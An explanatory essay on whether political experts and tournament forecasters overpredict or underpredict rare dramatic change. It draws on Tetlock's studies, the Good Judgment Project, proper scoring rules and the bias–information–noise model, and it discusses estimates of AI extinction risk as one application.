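# Whether forecasters overpredict or underpredict rare dramatic change

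## What it means to overpredict or underpredict rare change

Governments, investors and researchers often want a probability for something rare and disruptive, such as a war, a secession, a market crash or a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Psychologists and statisticians have spent decades checking such forecasts against events, and they disagree about which way the errors run. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running studies of political experts, forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, according to a summary by the investment-research site CXO Advisory. Critics of later forecasting tournaments worry about the opposite error, that forecasters habitually bet on nothing much happening. In the laboratory, the direction depends on how people learn the odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*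 (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues) found that people who had only their own experience to go on chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were.

The disagreement affects how people interpret low estimates of AI catastrophe. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster (a person with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Someone who has the expert studies in mind will suspect that even this is too high, while someone who thinks good forecasters predict the status quo too often will suspect that it is too low. Some of this disagreement is real, and some comes from using the same words for different measurements.

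### Base rates and the status quo

A base rate is the share of cases in which a kind of event happened, out of all the cases in which it could have happened. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, covers forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022. Of the 42 questions about whether a country would declare itself a nuclear power, 5 had the answer yes over 25 years, a base rate of 12%. Those five answers involve only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both years' lists. For secessions and border changes, the count was 9 out of 40, or 23%.

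Both percentages depend on the denominator. The researchers picked countries with a past or present weapons programme, or with a plausible capacity to build a bomb. If they had added all other countries, such as Iceland and Fiji, the base rate would have been lower, but the danger from Pakistan would have been the same. A forecaster's reference class is the set of past cases they treat as similar to the one at hand, and two careful people can choose different ones. A base rate also depends on the length of the period it covers. If an event has a 1% chance each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

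The status quo outcome is the one in which things stay as they are. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes Tetlock's earlier project, in which an expert divided ten points among three outcomes: a government retaining, losing or strengthening its position at the next election. An expert who gave 5 points to retaining, 3 to losing and 2 to strengthening put 50% on the status quo and 50% on change. In yes-or-no questions, the status quo can be either answer, so counting how often forecasters lean toward yes does not measure how much change they expect. For example, the status quo answer to "Will the president still be in office in December?" is yes.

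Researchers often compare people's forecasts with a no-change forecast, which assigns a 0% probability to every change. On the 25-year nuclear questions, this rule was right 37 times out of 42.

### Mean bias and calibration

Mean bias is the average forecast minus the observed frequency. If the forecasts average 16% and 10% of the events happen, the mean bias is +6 percentage points, which is overprediction. A negative figure is underprediction. Tetlock and colleagues found both in one project. At 25 years, the forecasts were about 6 points too high for nuclear proliferation and about 3 points too low for borders, and many of the same people answered both sets of questions.

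When the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecast can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by as much as 99. Random errors therefore pull the average forecast upward, even if nobody is inclined to expect dramatic change. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, mention earlier work in which a model could reproduce the overestimation seen in experiments by adding random error to people's subjective probabilities. So a positive mean bias is, by itself, weak evidence that forecasters expect dramatic change.

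A forecaster is calibrated if, at each level of probability, events happen about as often as the forecaster predicts. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. In an early check of calibration, the meteorologist Glenn Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). When the forecaster had said 80% or more, it rained no more than half the time.

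Mean bias can hide poor calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives 0% to fifty events and 20% to another fifty, and five events in each group happen. The average forecast and the actual frequency are both 10%, so the mean bias is zero, yet the forecasts for each group are off by ten points. Good calibration also doesn't require much skill. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives Pakistan and Iceland the same probability despite their different risks.

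### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. (Brier's own version added up the gaps for every possible outcome, so it ran from 0 to 2.)

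The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 10% forecast for an event that happens scores ln 0.1 = −2.30, and scores closer to zero are better. Some researchers, including Tetlock and colleagues, flip the sign so that lower is better here too.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give short proofs that both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. The two scores part ways near zero. These are the scores for an event that does happen:

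| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

On the Brier score, the forecaster who said 0.1% does barely worse than the one who said 1%. The same is true of expected scores. If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is small when f and q are both near zero. If the true probability is 1%, forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% worsens the expected score by about 0.00008.

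If an event's true probability is q, a forecast of zero is off by q, so it gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 2q. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event with a 10% chance. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.1000, which beats the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%, even though the event will happen one time in ten. He concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. That seems to me a stronger conclusion than the example supports, because a forecast of 10% would beat both with 0.0900.

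 Serafini and colleagues are less categorical and say that the choice of score should reflect the task.

The case for using the logarithmic score for rare catastrophes is fairly good. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it where the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, and Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for anyone who wants forecasters not to miss cataclysms. But the score is unstable, since a single surprise can outweigh a long record. Tetlock and colleagues also had to replace every 0% with 1% before they could compute logarithmic scores. Their answer scale used ten-point steps, and 65% of all judgments were zero. So a good Brier record is weak evidence that a forecaster can tell 0.1% from 1%.

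### Both errors in one set of forecasts

A forecaster can overpredict change on average and still underpredict particular changes. Suppose a forecaster gives 600 possible changes a 0% chance each and another 400 a 40% chance each, which implies that 160 will happen. If 30 of the first group and 70 of the second happen, the forecaster has overpredicted the total, which was 100, but underpredicted the 30 changes given a 0% chance.

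The average forecast is 16% and only 10% of the events occurred, so the forecaster overpredicts change overall. A critic who looks at the average will advise lower forecasts. That would improve the 40% forecasts, since only 17.5% of those events occurred, but the 0% forecasts were already too low, since 5% of these "impossible" events occurred.

The scores for this forecaster and some alternatives are as follows, with every 0% reset to 1% for the logarithmic score:

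| Forecast | Average forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for 600 events, 40% for 400 | 16% | 0.108 | −0.377 |
| No change: 0% for all | 0% | 0.100 | −0.470 |
| Base rate: 10% for all | 10% | 0.090 | −0.325 |
| 5% for the 600, 17.5% for the 400 | 10% | 0.086 | −0.305 |

The forecaster does worse than the no-change rule on the Brier score but better on the logarithmic score, so which one is better depends on the choice of score. The last row keeps the forecaster's sorting of events into more and less likely and corrects only the probabilities. It scores better than everything else in the table, so the forecaster could tell which events were more likely but gave them the wrong probabilities.

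For estimates of AI extinction, the relevant forecasts are those at or near 0%. A finding that forecasters overpredict change on average may come entirely from events to which they gave 20% or 40%. If so, it can't be used to judge the error in forecasts below 1%.

### Three kinds of rare change

The phrase "rare dramatic change" covers at least three different things.

Some rare events, such as border changes, earthquakes and the fall of governments, happen often enough for researchers to measure their frequency. Forecasts of these events can be too high or too low compared with that frequency, though the comparison depends on the choice of reference class.

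Other events have a base rate of zero. Tetlock and colleagues put nuclear war in its own category because there has been none since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The risk can be sizeable even when the base rate is zero. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 37% chance that it won't happen in a hundred years. The researchers point out that nobody can tell whether the annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. In 1997, their proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no war came, but they would have scored worse if one had.

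Lohn (2026) observes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe, so experts fall back on best guesses. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal writes that extrapolating from past deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this figure would describe current AI, while the worry is about future systems. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such numbers at all. Their unreliability is a reason to distrust a forecast such as 0.38%, but it doesn't show whether a better forecast would be higher or lower.

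The remaining kind is fast movement in a trend. Here the outcome is a quantity, such as economic output or a score on an AI test, and "no change" can mean that either its level or its growth rate stays the same. Suppose a quantity stands at 10 and has been doubling every year. In three years it will be at 10 if its level stays the same, or at 80 if its growth rate does. Passing 50 within three years would therefore be a dramatic change from the current level, but it is what the current growth rate would produce. A forecaster who gives this a 5% chance and then sees it happen has underpredicted change in the level, perhaps by doubting that the trend would last. That is a different mistake from giving too little probability to an event without precedent, and a person could easily make one and not the other.

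### Stated probabilities and choices

The discussion so far concerns the probabilities people state. Psychologists also infer from a person's choices how much weight that person gives to a rare outcome, and this weight can differ from the stated probability.

Barron and Yechiam had 24 students press one of two unmarked buttons 100 times. The safe button always lost 3 points. The risky button lost 20 points on 15% of rounds and nothing otherwise, so the average loss was the same. The students saw both results after each round. From round 51 on, they also estimated the chance that the 20-point loss would come up next. Their estimates averaged 27%, although they had seen the loss on about 16% of rounds. In those same rounds, they chose the risky button 80% of the time. At 27%, the risky button would lose an average of 5.4 points a round, so a student who believed that estimate and wanted to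 keep points should have pressed the safe one. Fifteen of the 24 students showed this conflict, overestimating the chance of the rare loss but choosing as if it were less likely than it was.

Researchers disagree about the psychology behind this. In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, Szollosi, Liang and Konstantinidis (2019) concluded that people's beliefs and choices are consistent with each other. Most of their participants wrongly thought that they could spot and exploit sequences in the outcomes, and this mistaken belief seemed to produce both errors. They also warn that group averages can mislead when individuals show different patterns. If they are right, beliefs and choices contradict each other less than they appeared to, but a researcher who recorded only the button presses would still have reported the opposite bias from one who recorded only the estimates.

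Barron and Yechiam found a similar pattern in a field study. Immediately after a suicide bombing, people thought the risk had gone down but behaved more cautiously. Forecasting tournaments collect only stated probabilities, so evidence about choices, such as households not buying flood insurance or governments neglecting to prepare for pandemics, gives no direct reason to raise a forecaster's probability.

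## What long-running studies of political experts found

Philip Tetlock ran his first forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union, and published the main results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The book is the usual source for the claim that experts expect too much change. Some of his forecasters also made predictions up to 25 years ahead, and he and his colleagues scored their nuclear and border forecasts in 2022.

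### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose jobs included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from them, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007). Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the number at about 28,000 in their essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Both figures probably describe the same data, since the basic question asked for three probabilities and a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

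Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of a question about economic growth. The status quo might be growth of 1.75% to 3.25%, and the other two possible outcomes are growth below or above that range. An expert can overpredict change on a question like this without expecting anything dramatic, because growth of 3.3% counts as a change. An ordinary election defeat also counts as a change.

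According to CXO Advisory's summary of the book, specialists overpredicted change more than "dilettantes", professionals answering questions outside their own field. The summary doesn't give the size of the error. The National's *Predictions of the future* gives figures for two groups with a strong outlook. Optimists typically gave a 65% chance to outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time. These errors are large, but both groups leaned heavily one way, so the average expert was probably much less wrong.

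Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his major finding was overconfidence. When experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Overconfidence can make experts overpredict or underpredict change, depending on which outcome they favour. An expert who puts 90% on one of three outcomes leaves 10% for the other two, which happen 30% of the time if the favourite happens 70% of the time. The expert therefore gave change too little probability if the favourite was the status quo, and too much if it was a coup.

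Specialist knowledge added little accuracy. Tschoegl and Armstrong write that the experts barely outperformed informed non-experts, if at all. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's view that there is no reason to think leading political scientists read emerging situations better than attentive newspaper readers do. Gardner and Tetlock say that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Some readers concluded that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock and colleagues say that Tetlock's book did not show this.

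Random guessing is an odd benchmark for predictions of change because it can overpredict change itself. A guesser who assigns equal probability to three outcomes, two of which are changes, puts 67% on change. If the status quo holds half the time, that is 17 points too high. An expert who knows little and spreads the probability fairly evenly will make the same error, even with no bias toward predicting dramatic events. This lack of knowledge can't easily explain why specialists overpredicted change more than dilettantes, unless the specialists knew less about their own subjects.

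The largest differences were between styles of thinking. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs interpret events through one big idea, while foxes combine many ideas and are more comfortable with uncertainty. Hedgehogs overpredicted change more than foxes did, according to CXO Advisory. They were also far more likely to call something certain or impossible, as Gardner and Tetlock report, and were wrong more often than right when they were boldest. Tetlock tried giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, but no reasonable amount raised the hedgehogs' scores to match the foxes'.

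Collins reports that the average hedgehog forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was close in accuracy to the average fox forecast. Averaging helps because optimists and pessimists partly cancel out, but it doesn't reduce the total probability they give to change. Suppose an optimist gives 60% to improvement, 30% to the status quo and 10% to decline, and a pessimist gives the reverse. Their average is 35%, 30% and 35%, which still puts 70% on change.

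### Why experts might expect too much change

To test one explanation, Tetlock asked some experts around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence how likely Canada was to break up. He then divided the question into detailed scenarios that combined election results, the referendum, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and asked for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, as they did for the simple question. According to Collins, they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among the foxes.

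Each scenario seemed plausible when the experts thought about it, and they didn't lower the probabilities of the other scenarios enough to compensate. CXO Advisory adds that imagining a scenario raised its estimated probability more when it involved change, and more for experts than for dilettantes. This might explain why specialists overpredicted change more. Someone who follows Canadian politics closely, for example, can think of more ways for Canada to break up.

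But the exercise affected foxes most, while hedgehogs overpredicted change more in their ordinary forecasts. If imagining many scenarios were the main cause, I would expect foxes to overpredict more. Hedgehogs may overpredict change because they stick to a single story. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock described experts who use their knowledge selectively to justify increasingly extreme long-term predictions, so knowing more makes their predictions worse.

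A simpler explanation is that experts neglect base rates. If incumbents win 80% of elections and a forecaster knows little else, Tetlock advises predicting that the incumbent will win. Experts tend to reason from the details of the case instead, and they give more weight to a good story about how a government could fall than to how rarely governments fall. The success of the more-of-the-same rule fits this explanation, although experts could also do worse than the rule because of random error. A forecaster who follows Tetlock's advice can still expect a better Brier score from saying 80% (0.16) than from saying 100% (0.20).

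Tetlock also blames the media. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, he imagines a television producer choosing an expert who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia over one who thinks the status quo will probably continue. Menand quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

I find this a less convincing explanation for the forecasts in the study. The experts were anonymous, so an exaggerated answer brought them no publicity. According to CXO Advisory, wanting to please reporters seemed unrelated to accuracy or thinking style. The media may select people who already expect dramatic change, which would distort what the public hears without affecting what most experts believe. Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest another reason hedgehogs survive. When Tschoegl worked as an economic forecaster in Tokyo, his clients consulted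 several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. An extreme forecast can be useful for that purpose even if it is usually wrong.

Experts were also slow to learn from their mistakes. After a wrong forecast, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 19% of the amount that Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence) required, and foxes by 59%, according to Collins. Experts whose forecasts had failed said the event had almost happened or would happen later. Some said they had made the right mistake, because it is better to be safe than sorry. Experts who raise their forecasts of bad events as a precaution will overpredict those events even if they judge the odds correctly. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such defences, but the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

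### Caplan's objection to the questions

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought Tetlock's choice of questions was unfair to experts. Tetlock left out questions that experts would find stupid, using what he called the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan's *Tackling Tetlock*, published on Bet On It, argues that this excluded the questions on which experts have reached a solid consensus. In Caplan's view, Tetlock's evidence of overconfidence therefore covers controversial questions but not the core findings of the experts' fields.

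Caplan developed the argument in a 2007 review essay, which he summarises in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* on Bet On It. He says Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, meaning random guessers. Because Tetlock offered only sensible answers, a random guesser could not make absurd mistakes. Collins gives the example of a forecast of million per cent growth, which was not an option. Caplan also notes that in the one major comparison with laypeople, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than both the experts and random guessing.

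Collins accepts much of this but replies that random guessing and undergraduates are the wrong benchmarks. Experts should be able to beat simple extrapolation, and they couldn't. That seems right to me, though extrapolation would also do very well on the easy questions Caplan wants to add, so adding them might not help the experts much in that comparison. In a comment on the original post, Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), the economist Robin Hanson called Caplan's idea a fine hypothesis and hoped someone would test it.

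The choice of questions also affects how large the overprediction looks. Suppose experts give change an average probability of 40% on 100 controversial questions and it happens on 30 of them, for a mean bias of +10 points. If the study adds 900 questions such as whether France will invade Spain next year, and the experts correctly give each a 0% chance, the average forecast falls to 4% and the frequency of change falls to 3%. The mean bias is then only +1 point, even though the experts are just as wrong about the controversial questions. The size of the bias in Tetlock's study is therefore not a reliable correction for forecasts on a different set of questions.

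### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Most forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* covered one to five years. For the longer-range study, Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Only the 1997 group answered the questions about secessions and border changes. A country counted as a declared nuclear power only if it had carried out a verifiable test explosion.

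Here is how often the events happened and the forecasts' average bias in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Years ahead | Proliferation: base rate | Proliferation: mean bias | Borders and secession: base rate | Borders and secession: mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | +2 (+1 to +3) | 10% | −3 (−5 to −2) |
| 10 | 10% | 0 (−2 to +1) | 13% | −1 (−3 to 0) |
| 25 | 12% | +6 (+3 to +8) | 23% | −3 (−5 to −1) |
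| All | 8% | +2 (+2 to +3) | 15% | −2 (−3 to −1) |

Tetlock and colleagues write that the underprediction of border changes is significant at 5 years but not at 10 or 25. However, their interval for all forecasters at 25 years runs from −5 to −1, which excludes zero. The separate intervals for experts and non-experts reach zero, so the statement may refer to those, or it may be a mistake.

I wouldn't put much weight on significance here, because the intervals seem to reflect differences among the forecasters and don't allow for the possibility that history could have gone another way. The researchers thought Iran was the only country that hadn't gone nuclear but had a moderately plausible chance of doing so. If Iran had tested a bomb by 2013, the answer would have been yes on both the 1988 and 1997 lists, and the 25-year overprediction would have shrunk from 6 points to about 1.

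The border result is just as sensitive. Critics could dispute whether the conflicts between Ethiopia and Eritrea and between China and India changed borders. Removing the Ethiopia-Eritrea conflict from the nine changes would bring the 25-year bias close to zero. Keeping it and adding the China-India conflict would take the bias to about −5. The events also weren't independent. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 followed India's, and several of the border changes involved the same states, including Russia and Serbia.

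So the study is better evidence against a universal rule that experts expect too much change than for a particular bias about either proliferation or borders. Its results also don't fit Tetlock's suggestion, in the Knowledge at Wharton interview, that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. The proliferation forecasts were furthest above the base rate at 25 years, and the border forecasts were already too low at 5 years.

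The specialists did better here than in the book. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they studied, since this makes their work seem more important. On proliferation, the specialists' mean bias was +1, compared with +3 for non-specialists. Specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, expertise made no clear difference.

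Both groups also beat the no-change forecast. Across all three periods, its Brier score was 0.08 on proliferation, compared with 0.03 for the experts and 0.06 for the others. On borders it scored 0.15, and the two groups scored 0.10 and 0.09. Forecasters can therefore overpredict change overall and still be more useful than always forecasting no change. The researchers say they chose slow-moving subjects to give people a reasonable chance of doing well, so the result may not hold for harder subjects.

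Forecasts above 50% were less reliable than those below it. Events given more than a 50% chance failed to happen about 35% of the time for proliferation and 26% for borders. Events given less than a 50% chance happened about 3% of the time for proliferation and 9% for borders. These figures mostly count the same few events many times, because each forecaster judged every country at three time horizons.

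Participants worked quickly, at about one country a minute, and the researchers told them to answer zero if their estimate was closer to 0% than to 10%. Because 65% of the answers were zero, this rounding could affect the measured bias. If everyone who answered zero had meant 2%, the average belief across all answers would have been 1.3 points higher than recorded. That would remove more than half of the overall underprediction on borders and increase the overprediction on proliferation. Rounding 7% up to 10% would have the opposite effect. The study can't show whether forecasts of 1% or 0.1% are too high or too low.

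### The nuclear-war forecasts

The 1997 question about nuclear war, defined as the use of nuclear weapons in combat, also covered 25 years. The proliferation experts put the chance at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. No one used nuclear weapons in combat during that period.

Twenty-five years without a nuclear attack is weak evidence about which group was right. If the true chance was 11%, there was an 89% chance of seeing no attack. If it was 18%, there was an 82% chance. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be correct should end up 52% confident in the lower one. If the lower estimate had been 1%, that confidence would have risen only to 55%. The lack of an attack therefore doesn't show that either group overpredicted nuclear war.

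The study also found that forecasters with better scores on nuclear war tended to see nuclear deterrence as robust, while those who saw it as fragile gave war a higher probability. I would be careful with this result too, because there was no war, so everyone who gave it a low probability scored well, whether or not they had understood deterrence correctly.

A good record on proliferation is little help in choosing between the nuclear-war forecasts. People's forecasts on the two subjects were almost uncorrelated, so there was no general tendency to see high or low risk in everything. At longer horizons the two groups nearly agreed. The experts put the chance of nuclear war within 100 years at 40%, and the others put it at 42%.

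### How risk adds up over time

A constant annual risk adds up over time, but more slowly than simple addition would suggest. If the chance of an event in one period is f and the periods are independent, the chance of avoiding it every time is (1 − f) multiplied by itself once for each period. The chance that it happens at least once in T periods is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% annual risk becomes a 63.4% risk over a century. Adding up the annual risks would give 100%, which is too high because it counts centuries with two or more events more than once. Treating the annual risk as the risk for the whole century would give 1%, which is far too low.

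The nuclear-war forecasts show how much this can matter. The table shows what each group's average 10-year forecast would imply for longer periods if the risk stayed constant.

| Years ahead | Experts' forecast | Constant risk from 5% | Others' forecast | Constant risk from 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

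The experts' averages are close to the formula over 25 and 100 years. The non-experts' averages appear to rise much too slowly, but part of the gap could come from averaging people who disagree. Suppose half of them said 0% for the first 10 years and half said 26%. Their average would be 13%, but if each person then applied the formula perfectly, the average for 100 years would be only 48%. The non-experts did disagree a lot, so their average is not a measure of how badly any one of them reasoned.

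Tetlock and colleagues avoided this problem on proliferation and borders by checking each person's forecasts separately. They used each 5-year forecast to calculate what the 10-year and 25-year forecasts should have been. Someone who said 20% for 5 years should have said 36% for 10 and 67% for 25. People raised their forecasts by an average of 4 points from 5 to 10 years and another 8 points from 10 to 25. Their answers were closer to the calculated values than to the results of simple addition, with an average gap of 8 points instead of 10. But when a 5-year forecast was 10% or more, most of the longer-range forecasts were below the calculated values. Proliferation experts came closest to those values.

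The researchers suggest that people anchor on their first number and don't move far enough from it. They also consider whether the real risk varied over time, but doubt that it did in 1997–2022. A third possibility is that the forecasters were unsure how large the constant risk was, in which case a forecast below the formula's result would not always be a mistake. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has a secret weapons programme. If it does, the risk of a test is 20% in each five-year period, and if it doesn't, there is no risk. The correct five-year forecast is 10%. The formula turns that into 41% over 25 years, but the correct answer is 34%, because five quiet years would be evidence that there was no programme.

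The coarse scale makes the result harder to interpret. An answer of 10% could have meant anything from 5% to 15%, which at a constant risk would become 23% to 56% over 25 years. The finding also leaves out everyone who began at zero. A person who believed that the 5-year risk was 4% had to answer zero, though the correct 25-year figure would be 18%. If that person then answered 20%, they would seem to have raised the risk too much, even though they had reasoned well.

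Raising risk estimates too slowly as the time horizon lengthens lowers long-range forecasts, but doesn't always make them too low. A forecaster who starts too high can end up about right by adjusting too little. The proliferation forecasts were too high at 5 years and, despite the slow adjustment, too high by even more at 25.

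## Whether tournament forecasters lean toward the status quo

The specialists in *Expert Political Judgment* expected too much change. Critics of Tetlock's next project suspect that its best forecasters expect too little, partly because they start by assuming that little will happen.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the US intelligence community, sponsored five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin every year. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. The questions covered topics such as pandemics, changes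 of leader, negotiations and economic shifts.

The project randomly assigned some volunteers to training in probability and some to teams. At the end of each year it named the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and let them work together. The training taught people to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of a case, to average estimates from different sources, and to beware of overconfidence and base-rate neglect. On most of the questions the base rate favoured no change, so a forecaster who took this advice would usually start by assuming no change. For example, a forecaster who was asked whether Syria's president would fall by a certain date would start from how often such leaders fall in that many months, then adjust as news came in.

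The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps, according to *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), which analyzed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 of the project's questions. Less skilled forecasters tended to re-enter their first answer or make rare, large revisions. Training seems to encourage small, frequent updates. The researchers wrote in Scientific American that volunteers randomly assigned to an hour of training made smaller and more frequent updates than the control group and were more accurate.

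Forecasters who update in small steps could react too slowly to events. Someone who starts at 5% and adds two points a week will be at only 13% after four weeks, even if an army has massed at the border. But Atanasov and colleagues found that small-step updaters owed their advantage in accuracy to their initial forecasts, so they probably had less to correct.

### Leaning on the status quo and erring toward it

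A forecaster who gives change a 20% chance on every question leans heavily toward the status quo, but makes no error on average if change happens on 20% of the questions. To show that forecasters err toward the status quo, a researcher has to find that change happens more often than their average forecast implies, on questions chosen without regard to their outcomes.

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) recoded the project's yes-or-no questions that stayed open for no more than 180 days so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. One question, for example, asked in September 2011 whether the European Union would make Serbia a candidate for membership by the end of the year, which it did not. The researchers' main results use forecasts from 30 days before each question resolved. They estimate that change happened about 19% of the time.

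### The bias–information–noise model

The researchers split forecasting error into bias, noise and a lack of information. In their example, a forecaster predicts the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. Without seeing either toss, the forecaster should say 25%. After seeing the first toss, the forecaster should say 0% if it was tails and 50% if it was heads. Those forecasts still average 25%, and they vary because the forecaster has learned something relevant.

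A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased. After seeing the first toss, this person says 0% or 60%, which averages 30%. A forecaster who mistakes a toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss will say 0% or 50% at random. These forecasts are noisy because they vary independently of the outcome.

For real events, the model adds up all the signals for and against a change into one number, Z\*. The change happens if Z\* is above zero. Z\* has a normal distribution with mean μ\* and variance 1, so the frequency of change is Φ(μ\*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A μ\* of −0.88 corresponds to 19%. Each forecaster has an imperfect impression of the total, Z, which three quantities describe:

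- The bias, μ, is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z\*.
- The information, γ, is the covariance of Z and Z\*. It runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything.
- The noise, δ, is the variance of Z minus γ.

In the model, forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, so they report a probability of Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)). Nobody can separate bias from noise in a single forecast, but the researchers can estimate both from many forecasts and outcomes.

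The bias term μ differs from mean bias, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency. Under the model's assumptions, the average forecast works out to

Φ((μ\* + μ) / √(1 + δ))

Noise makes the denominator larger, which pulls the average forecast toward 50%. If change happens 20% of the time, a noisy forecaster with a bias term of zero will therefore overpredict it. A forecaster with a negative bias term doesn't necessarily underpredict change, because noise may cancel out the bias.

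### How the groups compared

The table covers three groups on 140 questions for which the estimated frequency of change was about 20%. The average forecasts come from putting the paper's central estimates into the formula above.

| Group | Bias term (95% interval) | Noise | Average forecast of change | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | +0.36 (0.14 to 0.60) | 1.02 | 37% | 0.19 |
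| Trained teams | +0.22 (0.00 to 0.45) | 0.65 | 31% | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 (−0.30 to 0.12) | 0.28 | 21% | 0.08 |

Untrained individuals overpredicted change by about 17 percentage points, and trained teams by about 11. Noise accounts for nearly half of the untrained individuals' overprediction, since their average forecast would still have been 28% with the same noise and no bias.

The superforecasters' bias term is slightly negative, but its interval includes zero, and their average forecast is within a percentage point of the frequency of change. So there is no sign that, 30 days out, they gave change too little probability overall. Forecasting no change every time would have earned a Brier score of about 0.20, and a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.16. The superforecasters scored 0.08, which they could not have done without giving high probabilities to many of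 the changes that occurred. The untrained individuals did worse than the constant forecast.

Satopää and colleagues attribute more of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals to less noise than to either less bias or better information. They acknowledge that the noise term could include other kinds of error that the model omits, though their simulations make them doubt it.

These results concern changes that happened about one time in five, on subjects that IARPA chose, so they don't show how well superforecasters judge events with a chance of 1% or less. Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest ten percentage points made the answers less accurate, which suggests that superforecasters could tell a 10% risk from a 15% one. Telling 0.1% from 1% is a different skill, which the Brier score barely rewarded.

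### The last ten days

Superforecasters' average forecast fell below the actual frequency of change in roughly the last ten days before a question resolved, but the ordinary teams' average did not. Satopää and colleagues suspect that top performers were trying too hard to win and lowered their forecasts to 0% while change was still possible.

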